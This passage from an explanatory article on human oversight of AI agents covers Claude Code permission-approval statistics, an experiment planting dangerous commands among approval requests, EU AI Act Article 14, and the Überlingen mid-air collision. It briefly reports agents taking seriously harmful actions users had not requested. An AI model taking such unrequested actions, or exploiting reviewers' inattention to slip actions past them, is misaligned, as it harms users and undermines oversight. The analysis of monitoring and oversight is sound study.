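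| Learning to defer | Whether the person or the agent is likelier to be right on this case | Past human decisions and right answers for similar cases |
| Transfer of control | Whom to ask, how long to wait and when to buy time | Each decision-maker's quality and response time, and the cost of waiting |
| Adaptive frameworks | Which arrangement to use now | The current situation and how each arrangement performs in it |
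| Bayesian delegation | How much weight the AI's recommendation gets | A trusted reference process, the possible conditions, their losses and the penalties |

### Whether people use the final say

Escalating decisions to a person achieves little if the person approves every request. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask for the user's permission before acting. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

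Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. The testers blocked it 13.6 per cent of the time. A classifier, a model that screens each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

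If the insurer's manager also caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, a 20-euro check on a 4,000-euro payment would be worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeded 3.7 per cent. That threshold would be about 2.9 per cent at the early-session catch rate and about 10 per cent at the late-session rate. So sending her more claims makes each check less useful, which the usual threshold calculation leaves out.

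Placing a person behind the classifier would not have helped much either. The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six of them.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and might have been more careful with their own files, but they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have encouraged some care. The experiment also can't separate automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine proposes, from boredom or failure to understand the command.

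Weaker evidence from real use points the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those using the classifier. A language model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own settings.

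Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic also still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is reasonable if people look more carefully at requests when they are rare, but the experiment did not test people who see only a few important requests.

### Telling trust from inattention

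If 97 per cent of requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97 per cent, so a 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they don't accept everything, though some of those rejections probably reflected changed wishes or matters of taste rather than errors in the plans. The replaced command is much better evidence of inattention because everybody knows the right answer.

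An earlier report, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives a more favourable picture of experienced users. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

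That is plausible, but users who no longer approve each step have fewer other ways to correct the agent, so they could interrupt more often even if they paid less attention. Users also interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions the experienced users missed, and people who had bad experiences may have stopped using the product before 750 sessions.

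Trust is justified when the reviewer has good evidence that errors are rare and still reacts when something looks wrong. Suppose one payment in a thousand is wrong, and a perfect check would save an average of 4 euros but cost 20. The manager is then right not to read each claim closely, and the insurer shouldn't send them to her. But if she approves a claim just as quickly when the customer changed bank accounts yesterday, she has stopped paying attention. Time per claim alone isn't enough to tell justified trust from inattention. The recruiters who spent less time checking a better algorithm could have been responding sensibly to its accuracy, and only their results showed that they weren't.

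The insurer can measure the difference by planting the same kind of unmarked test claims it would use for its reviewer agents, including faulty ones with and without obvious warning signs. It should record her catch rate by the number of claims she has already seen that day, and use that rate as *h* in the escalation formula. Planting too many would distort the test, since people look harder when they expect to find faults.

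It may also help to ask her to approve one plan for the whole claim, such as "treat the leak as sudden, price laminate and pay the customer directly", instead of twelve separate steps that she is likely to click through with little thought. The agent can also help spot doubtful cases. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. As Anthropic acknowledges, this doesn't show that it stopped at the right moments.

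### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider may build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

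- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 14 therefore doesn't require a person to approve every decision. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

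The requirement covers what people are able to do and sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. A manager who has a working stop button and good training but catches 13.6 per cent of errors might satisfy much of the list. Whether her oversight is "effective" would be debatable, and tests with planted errors would be more useful evidence than a log of approvals.

The Act's original timetable applied Article 14 to listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies can find the date that applies to their system in the current consolidated text. The listed uses include credit scoring and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not settling claims for kitchen damage, so the invented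 pipeline would probably fall outside the article.

### Two authorities with opposite orders

A pipeline can also fail when two authorities give orders at the same time. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend.

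Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their system's instruction, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his order to descend without knowing about the systems' instructions. Both aircraft descended, and they collided less than a minute after his first order, killing all 71 people on board.

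The rules of the time did not make clear enough whether pilots should follow the controller or the onboard system when the two conflicted. German investigators found that the instructions from regulators, the manufacturer and airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. Some guidance described obeying controllers as the main protection against collisions and the onboard system as a supplement.

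Lee and Bass (2014), in *Delegation for authority and autonomy*, model a case based on the collision as competing delegations. One crew receives opposite instructions from the controller and the onboard system, while the other receives only the onboard system's instruction. The controller's order becomes hazardous because the second aircraft is following an instruction that its system has coordinated with the first aircraft's system. Lee and Bass note that the information available to each party and the timing of the instructions can interfere with following the procedures.

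The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, later made it explicit that pilots must follow the onboard system's order even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. The only exception is when following the order would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is responding to such an order, the controller must not try to redirect the aircraft.

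This rule makes sense even if the machine doesn't have better judgement in general. The onboard systems issue compatible orders to both aircraft within seconds, but the orders reliably keep the aircraft apart only if both crews obey. A person who overrides one order may cause the collision she is trying to prevent. Article 14's power to override therefore needs some care in systems where other people or agents are already acting on the automated decision.

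The insurer could face a milder conflict if its fraud model freezes payments to a suspicious bank account while the manager, unaware of the freeze, approves a claim payable to it. The insurer might decide that the freeze overrides her approval, that the payment code notifies her at once, and that only the head of fraud can lift the freeze. Unlike an aircraft, a payment can usually wait while people resolve a disagreement. But an order for an emergency plumber can't wait if water is still pouring into the flat below, so the insurer might do better to let the order to send one take precedence and settle who pays afterwards.
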